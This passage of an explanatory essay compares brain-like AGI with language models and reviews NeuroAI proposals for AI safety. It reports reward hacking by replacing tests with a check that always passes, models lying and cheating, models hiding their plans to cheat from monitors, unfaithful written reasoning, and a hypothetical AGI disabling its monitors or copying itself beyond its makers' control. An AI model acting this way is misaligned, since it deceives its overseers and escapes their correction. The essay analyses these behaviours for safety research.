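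Byrnes agrees with much of this. He defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward, and *Reward Function Design* warns that designing a reward function is not the same as designing motives. But he puts more weight than Turner on what happens later. A brain never stops learning, so in his view a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. If the tidy robot ever knocked over the bin and refilled it, it would get a reward for each piece and might gradually turn into the other robot. It might also avoid knocking over the bin because it liked tidy floors, and so keep its original aim. Which happens could depend on accidents early in training, so it is hard to predict an AGI's values from its reward function alone.

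### Human feedback and written principles

Developers already train language models on a form of approval, using a model that predicts human raters' judgements. Like Byrnes's learned predictors, this model generalizes from a limited number of real reactions to new cases. Human feedback can reward the wrong thing. In 2017 OpenAI researchers used it to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. In a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, a reader asked Byrnes whether an AGI with approval reward might fool people in the same way. He replied that he had "strong concerns" but no proof that the idea would fail.

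With human feedback, a rater can judge only what the model shows them, so a lie that the rater misses gets a good score. Byrnes's approval reward would instead depend on what the AGI believes people feel, or would feel if they knew, so it could punish a lie that only the AGI knew about. However, the AGI might learn to avoid thinking about its lies, as people sometimes do.

AI developers can describe the motives they want in words. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgements help supply the reward. Genes can't contain the sentence "be honest", which is why the brain needs something like Byrnes's chain of detectors and predictors. A language model has already learned from text what honesty means, so its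 developers can refer to it by name. This removes much of the problem that Byrnes's theory is meant to solve. The problem that Turner described remains, because training might produce a model that has learned what a judge will accept as honest instead of one that cares about honesty.

With both approaches, developers also have to decide how long to keep correcting the learner. If the corrections continue, the learner may eventually reach situations where they no longer reflect what people intended, and learn the wrong lesson. If the corrections stop, the old lessons may lose their meaning as the learner forms new concepts. Developers of language models can reconsider this each time they train a new version, but a brain-like AGI that learned all the time would face the problem continuously. Byrnes leans towards letting the corrections continue, mainly because people already live that way,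 and their values keep changing with their circumstances.

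## What else can brain research offer AI safety?

Neuroscience might help with safety problems that have little to do with an AI's motives. Brains cope well with strange inputs, and neuroscientists have spent decades studying networks that nobody can understand just by looking at them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates these and other possibilities. It is a roadmap for the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience and longevity research.

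The roadmap sorts safety problems using a scheme that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018. *Robustness* means that a system copes with unexpected or hostile inputs. *Specification* means that it does what people meant, even if they described it badly. *Assurance* means that people can check whether it is working as intended. Some proposals would simulate a whole mind, which might help with all three, and the roadmap groups these under *simulation*.

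| Proposal | Safety problem | Verdict of Mineault and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model the brain's sensory systems and copy what makes them hard to fool | Robustness | Feasible for visual areas in animals, but the direct path to more robust AI looks narrow |
| Simulate an animal or person, with a virtual body, from recordings of behaviour and brain activity | Simulation | Progress likely, but the value for safety rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate |
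| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | Simulation | Perhaps the most direct path to human-like AI, but much of the necessary data is missing |
| Build modular models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance | Large possible payoff, but the data, computing and software would be expensive |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Good results in vision, little work on language, and cheaper data on behaviour to compete with |
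| Train AI in stages that follow evolution | Specification | Should lead to fewer bizarre errors, but so far there is only a plan for testing this |
| Infer what the brain rewards and what it learns to optimise | Specification | Promising but hard, because present methods can't single out the right answer |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance | A rich source of ideas, though AI researchers may already have absorbed many of them |

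The forum post *NeuroAI for AI safety* lists the seven proposals in the roadmap's first version, which did not include the proposal about evolution. Byrnes's plan to copy social instincts falls under the proposal to infer what the brain rewards.

Mineault and colleagues prefer proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Most NeuroAI research has instead emphasized capability. Zador and colleagues, for example, built their 2026 research plan around things that AI does badly. A proposal also has to work on systems as capable as the leading models of 2026, but most experiments so far have used much smaller ones.

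### Images that fool machines

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. One explanation is that training encourages a network to use any pattern that helps predict the right label. Many of these patterns are faint and mean nothing to people, so an attacker can alter them without visibly changing the picture. People rarely make such mistakes, which suggests that the human visual system relies on patterns that are harder to disrupt.

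Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to transfer this sturdiness from mice. They showed the animals 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify a separate set of small images, and added a penalty whenever its own internal responses to a pair of the mice's photographs were more or less similar than the mice's:

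penalty = (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_mouse)²

Here S is the similarity, and the function arctanh stretches the ends of the scale. If the similarity is 0.8 in the mice and 0.2 in the network, the penalty is about 0.80. If the network's similarity rises to 0.7, the penalty falls to about 0.05. The mice did not need to know what the photographs showed, because the network learned the labels separately.

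When Li and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test images, the network got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. It also resisted deliberate attacks better and lost only a little accuracy on clean images. Scrambled mouse data and similarities from another artificial network also helped, but less than the real data. The raw recordings did not give the same boost, because neurons respond so variably to the same picture. Li and colleagues had to train a second model to predict the neurons' responses and use its predictions instead.

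Dapello, Marques and colleagues noticed that networks with a layer resembling monkey primary visual cortex (V1) were harder to fool. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), they therefore put a fixed model of V1 in front of ordinary vision networks. The model detects stripes of various widths and angles, with settings drawn from measurements of real neurons, and adds some neuron-like randomness. According to Mineault and colleagues, it raised accuracy under strong attack by 37 percentage points in one widely used network and by 18 in an older one.

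Nobody knows quite why this works. A conference reviewer of the 2020 paper supported publication but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because there was no clear explanation. The exact biology seems to matter a little. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that replacing the measured mix of detectors with an even spread reduced robustness to corrupted images by about 9% in relative terms. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex.

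These gains look smaller beside the standard defence, *adversarial training*, in which developers generate misleading images and train the network to label them correctly. Most of the studies that used brain data compared their networks only with undefended ones. Mineault and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for the brain and supplied unlimited noise-free data. They trained student networks on a small set of simple artificial signals and then attacked them. A student that had learned only the labels scored 45%, one that had also copied the similarities in the teacher's internal activity scored 62%, and one that had adversarial training scored 68%. Combining copying with adversarial training added at most one more point, which a developer might also get by doubling the computation. In a second simulation, with photographs,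 adding noise to the teacher's activity reduced and eventually eliminated the benefit of copying.

Adversarial training hasn't solved the problem of adversarial examples either. The best defended networks for small images took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. A new principle from the visual cortex could therefore be valuable, but training networks to match brain recordings has not yet produced one.

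Recent work also suggests that the link between robustness and resemblance to people is not simple. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak and colleagues, 2025) compared 118 vision models and found that the more human-like ones tended to be harder to fool, but the relationship depended on how human-likeness was measured. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a network can resist attacks without sorting images as people do. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found that AI can help neuroscience in turn, because using an adversarially trained model lets researchers reconstruct what a person saw from their brain activity more accurately.

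People now use vision-language models every day to answer questions about pictures, but a persistent user can sometimes talk a model out of a correct answer. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports that models resist this pressure better if their responses to images more closely match those of the early visual cortex. If developers could get the same protection by deliberately increasing this match, that would be a better reason to use brain data than another gain on small images.

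Robustness to misleading images mostly benefits safety, since it does little to improve a classifier's performance on ordinary images. But these experiments don't show that brain data would make a leading 2026 model harder to fool. Attackers can also use text against such a model, and V1 has no defence against text that the model could copy.

### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

Training on brain data might also teach a model how people arrive at their answers. Developers normally see only what people write, say or choose. Two people can choose the same answer for different reasons, and a model that copies the choice may learn a shortcut that fails in new situations.

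In the usual experiment, volunteers listen to stories in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. Researchers play the same stories to a speech model and add a layer that predicts each block's response from the model's internal activity. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the prediction errors, and test the model on ordinary language tasks. Omer Moussa and colleagues did this in 2024 with three families of speech models. Afterwards, the models matched the brain's language areas better, relied less on the raw sound, and improved at tasks such as recognising speech and telling types of sentence apart.

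Speech models trained on brain recordings seem to learn something more general than one person's brain activity. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that models performed better on tasks that depend on meaning after training on several people's recordings. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), the tuned model also became better at predicting activity in brain regions and people left out of its training.

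A model might improve just because it had extra training, so these experiments need a control. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) gives language models further training to produce three versions, one that matches the brain's responses less closely, a control that keeps its original match, and one that matches them more closely. The control did significantly better than the less closely matched version (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in twenty). The more closely matched version beat the control in every setting, also by a statistically significant margin. But the original model, without any of this training, was still stronger in some settings, so the benefit from the brain data did not always make up for the harm from the extra training.

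All of these gains are in language ability, which is a capability. In the most direct test of a safety benefit, researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and saw no improvement. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data.

More data would be expensive. Other researchers have estimated that many kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10 bits of information a second, and speech about 39. Electrodes implanted in the brain have reached 6.6 to 13.3 bits a second, but they require surgery. The best fMRI figure that Mineault and colleagues found is 6.95, from a study that decoded text. One project scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. At that rate, each viewer would yield

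50 × 3,600 × 6.95 ≈ 1.25 million bits

At four bits per token, this is about as much information as 310,000 tokens of text, or two or three novels. The comparison is rough, because a text decoder misses whatever else the scan contains. Still, a leading language model trains on trillions of tokens.

Asking people questions is much cheaper than recording their brain activity and already brings some of the same benefits. In one method, volunteers see three images and judge which are most alike. One model learns to imitate their judgements and produces many more, which developers use to fine-tune a separate vision model. The tuned model learns new categories from fewer examples and performs better on unfamiliar images. To justify its extra cost, brain data would have to reveal something that people can't or won't report, such as a private doubt about an answer they have just approved. Detecting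 such doubts would help in training honest models, but researchers have not yet shown that a scanner can do this reliably enough.

### Neuroscience methods for opening up a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an artificial neural network. Mineault and colleagues list ten kinds of method that neuroscience and interpretability both use in some form, including mapping what a single neuron responds to and switching neurons off to see what stops working.

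The clearest case of a method carrying over from neuroscience began in 1996, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in V1 respond to short edges at particular angles. They had a program learn basic patterns and rebuild patches of photographs from them, using as few patterns as possible for each patch, a principle they called *sparse coding*. The learned patterns looked like the edges that V1 cells respond to.

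Almost thirty years later, AI researchers used the same principle on language models. One unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, and estimates of the proportion that respond to just one range from 0% to 35%. A *sparse autoencoder* therefore looks at a whole layer at once. It treats the layer's activity, a long list of numbers **x**, as a sum of a few "features", each with a fixed direction **d** and a strength *f*:

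**x** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Training looks for directions and strengths that make this quantity small:

‖**x** − Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. If two features of strength 3 and ten features of strength 1 describe the activity equally well, the second term is 6λ for the pair and 10λ for the ten, so the method uses the pair.

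In 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to look for up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found features related to deception and flattery, and researchers hope to use such features to detect or suppress this kind of behaviour.

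It is harder to say how much credit neuroscience deserves, since engineers had been using sparse coding for years to compress and clean up signals. The same doubt applies to the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it essentially equivalent to a method neuroscientists had by 2006 for working out from a brain scan what a person was seeing or thinking about. But a simple classifier is an obvious thing to try, and AI researchers could easily have come up with it themselves.

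Methods borrowed from neuroscience can also have the same problems when applied to AI. To find the brain areas that people use to think about other minds, neuroscientists compare activity during stories about a character's false belief with activity during stories about an outdated photograph. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies this technique to language models. An earlier study used the same kind of comparison to look for a "language network" in these models, picking the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that a few units have extremely large values whatever the text, so they tend to show large differences too. Removing them may damage the whole model, which would look like evidence of a language network. Jonas and Kording had a similar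 problem with their "Donkey Kong transistors", which the game needed in order to run but which were not specific to it.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model's units as if they were points in a brain scan. It uses a standard fMRI technique to find groups of units that are active together, and shows that some of these groups are crucial to the model's performance.

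Interpretability is the best of these three uses of neuroscience for safety in 2026. Its methods already work on large language models, and people want them mainly to check and correct those models, although developers could also use the findings to make models more capable. The methods are still far from sufficient. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that current explanations usually cover only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons. It is also unclear how much more neuroscience can contribute, because many of its tools exist to cope with noise and missing data, whereas AI researchers can record every unit in a network exactly.

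### Scarce data and flat scores

Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of brain recordings of all kinds. In one major archive, ten datasets make up more than 94% of the single-neuron recordings from animals. To predict 80% of the predictable part of a neuron's response to photographs, researchers would need about 3 hours of recording in a monkey's V1 and 26 hours in V4, which processes the signal later. Sessions with the best current probes last three or four hours.

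The number of neurons that researchers can record with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years. Mineault and colleagues use an estimate that AI computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, so it would grow 75- to 1,350-fold over the same 5.2 years. The number of neurons that researchers can record with imaging doubles every 1.6 years, which is still slower than AI computing.

A more puzzling obstacle is that better AI doesn't reliably resemble the brain more closely. The Brain-Score benchmarks measure how well a vision model's internal activity predicts recordings from the visual system. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine of the Brain-Score datasets had hardly changed in six years, although models had improved greatly at other tasks. Other researchers found that as image classifiers became more accurate, they matched the brain less well.

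The models may all be too similar for any to stand out, or the scores may be too noisy or too coarse to tell them apart. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were not translating German. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the brain does. Training a model to raise its score may also make it copy features that have nothing to do with what makes people robust or sensible.

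### Rao's proposed architecture

In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose changing the design of AI systems instead of training existing ones on brain data. They argue that language models lack three things that brains have: actions closely tied to predictions, a hierarchy of goals and sub-goals, and memory for particular events.

Their example is a trip to buy a ripe avocado. A high-level network would set sub-goals, such as driving to the shop and choosing the fruit. A lower-level *policy network* would choose an action, such as a gentle squeeze, and send a copy of the command to a separate *world model*. The world model would predict how the avocado should feel and compare this with the sensor readings. A large mismatch would show that the system was wrong about something, and the system could store the event and replay it later, during an offline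 period like sleep. A language model could be part of this system, or stay outside it and handle conversation.

Rao and colleagues expect such a system to be safer because it could check its beliefs against the results of its actions, and so would make fewer things up. They also expect it to be easier to inspect, because predicting, acting and remembering would happen in separate parts.

Researchers have tested pieces of this design on a small scale. Rao's group has built models that learn the parts of objects and navigate mazes built from reusable rooms and corridors. Keeping the world model separate from the policy helped these systems transfer what they had learned to new tasks. Other groups have given networks writable memory, or have added world models to language models and found that they reasoned more coherently about physical situations. But the article reports no experiment with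 the whole architecture and no safety test, and its claims about energy use and robustness on new problems are hypotheses.

Planning, acting and remembering would also make a system more capable, and developers already give language models tools and memory for that reason. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on whether people could understand the separate parts. In Rao's design a sub-goal is a list of numbers, so somebody would still have to work out what it means. A language model that writes its plan in English is easier to check, as long as it follows that plan.

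## Would AGI modelled on the brain be safer than AGI built from language models?

Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than AGI built from language models. He has spent years studying its safety because he expects somebody to build it anyway. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he argues that unless someone comes up with a new idea, a brain-like AGI would pursue its goals ruthlessly and not care whether people lived or died. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025).

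Language models have not been shown to be safe either. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

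### Imitation and reward

A language model imitates its training text, so it will tend to apologise after a mistake if people in that text usually do. Byrnes points out that people learn differently. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how the queue works, but will join it only if they want ice cream themselves or like doing what other people do. Byrnes attributes people's liking for doing what others do to inborn social drives. He thinks that a brain-like AGI without such drives would understand people as a hunter understands deer, and would be kind only as long as kindness served its goals.

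Kindness in human text is mostly sincere, so a language model starts with far more sincere kindness than feigned kindness. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of its behaviour is sincerely kind, 2% is feigned kindness that it would drop if it had more to gain, and the rest is rude or muddled. Training on human feedback can remove the rude and muddled behaviour, but raters can't tell sincere kindness from well-feigned kindness, so the ratio between them stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes thinks that rewarding the model for completing tasks by any means then makes feigned kindness more common. A brain-like AGI would not start with mostly sincere kindness unless engineers wrote a reward function that produced it.

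Byrnes uses partly invented figures to illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation. Before training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reward for correct answers to 30%. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases.

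However, this is a poor way to measure motives. A disposition to win at any cost might take very little information to specify, and the last few factors of ten are when the model learns what gets rewarded. Current models already show signs of this. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can get full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted to training models on tasks where cheating was rewarded. He also cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

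So language models have an advantage over brain-like AGI here, but it shrinks as developers rely more on reward, and it is unclear how quickly. *RL in Name Only?* argues that researchers usually set up training on reward so simply that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. If so, present models may provide little evidence about an agent that learns nearly everything from reward over years of acting in the world.

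Flawed rewards would also have different effects in the two kinds of system. Byrnes expects the reward function of a brain-like AGI to be ordinary computer code, which rewards exactly what it specifies. His example is a program that learned to pause *Tetris* forever to avoid losing. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to its original behaviour. If they train it too hard to score well with the model that predicts raters' judgements, it may start repeating one word, which is useless but harmless. A brain-like AGI would become competent through reward, so training it hard on a flawed reward could make it very good at pursuing the wrong thing.

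Having the reward function in code does have advantages. Engineers could read it, and Byrnes guesses that the part of the human reward function behind compassion and norm-following would take dozens to hundreds of lines. Engineers would also choose the AGI's drives directly, whereas evolution could only select genes that built drives, which then shaped what people wanted. This is one reason Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, who often compares training an AI to evolution.

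### Learning after release

Developers can test a language model before releasing it and be fairly sure that customers will get the same model. A brain-like AGI would keep changing its own connections as it worked. Byrnes argues that it might have good intentions when tested and different ones a year later, because it would have thought of new options and new ways to describe the world. Testing could also miss dangerous abilities that the AGI developed only later.

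Continual learning would make supervision harder too. One proposal is for a weaker, trusted AI to check a small sample of a stronger AI's decisions. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months building a company, and its supervisor checks one decision in a thousand. Whether that decision is sensible may depend on everything the stronger AI has learned about the company's customers, staff and suppliers. Byrnes thinks the supervisor would have to learn nearly all of this as well, so checking one decision would be almost as much work as checking them all. Learning the same new ideas might also change the supervisor's motives.

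On the other hand, a system that never stops learning can be corrected as soon as it does something wrong. Byrnes therefore thinks people worry too much about how such an AGI's motives will carry over to most new situations. The exceptions are actions it avoids trying and actions it can't undo, such as copying itself to computers outside its makers' control or rewriting its own reward function.

Fixed weights are safer for now, but Byrnes expects any language model that became AGI to need some form of open-ended learning. An agent that keeps notes for months already carries a little of the risk of open-ended learning, though people can at least read the notes.

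### Inspecting and predicting a mind

Language models can reason in words before they answer, so people or other programs can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. But the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models test questions that included hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

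Even so, imperfect written reasoning is better than none. A brain-like AGI might talk to itself as people do, but most of its thinking would be patterns of activity that nobody had labelled.

A brain-like AGI might make up for some of this by having parts with known functions. Rao and colleagues make that argument for their own brain-inspired design. In Byrnes's picture, a brain-like AGI would have a separate value function that estimated how good each plan was. If engineers saw the estimate jump whenever the AGI considered disabling its monitors, they would have a clear warning. Knowing what each part does would tell them where to look, but they would still have to recognise that thought among millions of learned concepts.

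Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that one kind of system could be much harder to make safe than the other. But in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he expects human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AI to work on both.

People might also find brain-like AGI easier to predict if its drives resembled their own. But AGI counts as brain-like if it shares the brain's main algorithms, whatever its drives. If its drives were unlike human ones, knowing how people behave would be little help, and might lead observers to trust friendly behaviour too readily. Language models at least begin by copying people, although they don't always generalise as people do. Some users have got them to break their rules with strange prompts, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened people.

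Whole brain emulation would come closest to a familiar mind. But small changes in brain chemistry can alter memory and personality, so if an emulation of a trustworthy person had slightly wrong learning rules, it might act like that person when drunk.

### A sudden jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that brain-like AGI would "foom", slang for an extremely fast rise in an AI's abilities. He expects the method for building it to look unimportant until shortly before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that thinks much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses that once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most another 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on improving language models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

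Byrnes argues that language models become useful quickly because they copy what people already know, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player was hard, but taking it well beyond that level was comparatively easy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI that could do useful intellectual work would likewise have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence.

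Engineers could then make it larger and faster, run many copies and combine what the copies learned. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in the existing papers on how the brain works, of which Byrnes estimates there are 100,000. None of this requires the AGI to improve itself, though Byrnes thinks it could do that too. He doubts anyone would release an early version, since its developers would have more to gain by improving it. Safety researchers would then have almost no time to study a weak brain-like AGI before a strong one existed.

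Greenblatt replies that he expects a less efficient version to come first, running on a very large computer cluster and probably combined with language models. He expects somebody to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also doubts that a simple idea has to produce results quickly. The main ideas behind modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's systems took years.

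He draws a different lesson from Go as well. By his rough estimate, a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the average player, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above. AlphaZero gained between 2 and 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, so it needed something like 30 to 300 times as much to get from one level to the other. For AI that is matching top experts, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate the same climb would take

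10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much computation.

Whether that would be slow depends on how much computing the first human-level AGI needs. If it ran on one gaming card, the computing power of 38,000 cards would fit in one existing large data centre. If it needed 100,000 AI chips, the same 38,000-fold increase would take nearly four billion chips. Much of the dispute about speed is therefore about how much computing the brain's method requires.

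Byrnes challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name something that would hold progress back for years without also preventing early successes. Greenblatt answers that an early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and that reducing this would take time. This answer is reasonable because new AI methods have usually started out inefficient.

One of Byrnes's supporting claims also looks less plausible now. In 2025 he expected language models to help find the new method only in the way a search engine does. METR estimates that AI has since become the main reason Anthropic's research is speeding up. AI might therefore do much more to help find the brain's method, at a time when it was already doing a large share of the research. The arrival of brain-like AGI would then be a smaller change, though Byrnes says it would be dangerous whoever discovered it.

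### How many chips is a brain worth?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of the brain's processing in a 2020 report. One of his methods counts the signals that cross synapses and asks how many simple arithmetic operations a computer would need for each. As Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per signal:

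- low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second
- high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Carlsmith's range equals the peak speed of between a hundredth of an H100 and a hundred H100s.

Byrnes thinks the low figures for synapses and signals are more realistic, and that one operation per signal is enough. He sets a cautious upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card from 2022, can do about 8 × 10¹³. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with this card could run an AGI as clever and fast as the mathematician John von Neumann, once engineers had spent a few years making the software efficient.

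Whole brain emulation would need far more. A 2026 estimate puts it at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with eight operations per update, takes

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Most of these updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. If the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the total falls to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. Memory then becomes the bottleneck. At 16 bytes per synapse, the emulation needs 2.7 million gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so just storing the brain's current state would take 34,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, even 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

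| Estimate | Operations a second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI (Byrnes's upper limit) | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| The brain's processing (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Whole brain emulation (2026 estimate) | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 10,000 to 40,000, because of memory |

The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. An emulation has to keep track of every synapse, while a brain-like AGI only has to do the same job as the brain. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop vastly more computation than multiplying them directly. Byrnes's other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 million cycles a second. A nearly perfect software copy needed a PC running at 3 billion cycles a second, a thousand times as fast. Rougher copies that played the same games ran well on PCs running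 at 25 million cycles a second.

This explains why emulation needs so much computing power but doesn't establish that brain-like AGI would need little, because nobody yet knows the algorithm. Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong. Engineers might miss one of the brain's efficient tricks and make up for it with more chips. Memory could also be a problem. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, but raised this to 100 in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That is more than the gaming card's memory can hold, although Byrnes stands by his overall estimate. If an AGI had to store something for every synapse, he thinks it might need 10 to 100 terabytes, or about 125 to 1,250 H100s. Chips also reach their top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, and the brain's signals are sparse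 and irregular.

Training would take more computation than running the finished system, but perhaps not much by current standards. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/300 of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Ten H100s at full speed would take about 73 days. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, because he thinks an AGI could learn more efficiently than people do.

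### Rules that track chips

Many proposals for governing AI rely on the most capable systems needing thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count. Suppose a law required owners of more than 1,000 H100s to register them and report their use. It would cover the training of any leading language model and a brain emulation, which needs at least 10,000 H100s, but not a brain-like AGI that a small company trained on ten H100s.

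Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AGI once the method was known. Knowing where the large data centres are would then help only slightly. A much lower limit on computing power would cover universities, film studios and eventually people who play video games. The right limit would also be hard to choose. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that engineers have a science of handling uranium without setting off a chain reaction, but nobody has an equivalent for computers. The post treats a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, as almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers as almost certainly unsafe, and raises the question of where between them to set the limit.

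Governments could try to control the knowledge instead of the chips. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless as long as the work consists of researchers publishing small experiments. He notes that when the United States restricted the export of an encryption algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and a court found the restrictions unconstitutional.

Counting chips could still be useful in two ways. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will waste computing power, they will need clusters large enough to notice, and governments might have a year or more to act. Large clusters could also run many more AGIs. If each AGI needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, 20,000 H100s could run about 200,000 copies, while a gaming PC could run one. Byrnes replies that one AGI with von Neumann's abilities might be enough to design a pandemic, however many better-behaved copies ran elsewhere.

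Low computing needs would also weaken an argument for building AGI soon. Some people, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have suggested that an earlier AGI would be safer because the world would have fewer chips for it to spread to. If one gaming PC can run an AGI, the world already has far too many chips for building it earlier to help in this way.

### Could language models keep their advantages?

Byrnes doesn't think developers can avoid the dangers of brain-like AGI by building AGI from language models instead. He doesn't believe language models can become AGI, though he admits he could be wrong. If they did, he expects that the resulting AGI would soon invent the brain-like kind, since he sees no reason to think it would be wiser or better at cooperating than people are. Most importantly, he thinks developers could reach AGI with language models only by relying much more on reward and letting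 the models keep learning after release, which would remove what makes them comparatively safe.

The last reason has the best evidence, because developers already rely somewhat more on reward than they used to. But they can choose how far to go. For instance, they could keep the weights fixed between tested versions, or avoid training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning. Each precaution might make the model somewhat less capable, so a company in a close race would be tempted to drop the precaution.

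Greenblatt expects the two routes to merge. Developers could start with a language model and add a brain-like method for judging plans and learning from experience. The combined system would begin with human habits and a large vocabulary for describing its aims, which a purely brain-like AGI would lack. Byrnes's worries about reward and continual learning would then apply to the added parts, and the more the system relied on them, the less its behaviour would depend on what it had copied from people.

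## Which brain research should be sped up, and which slowed?

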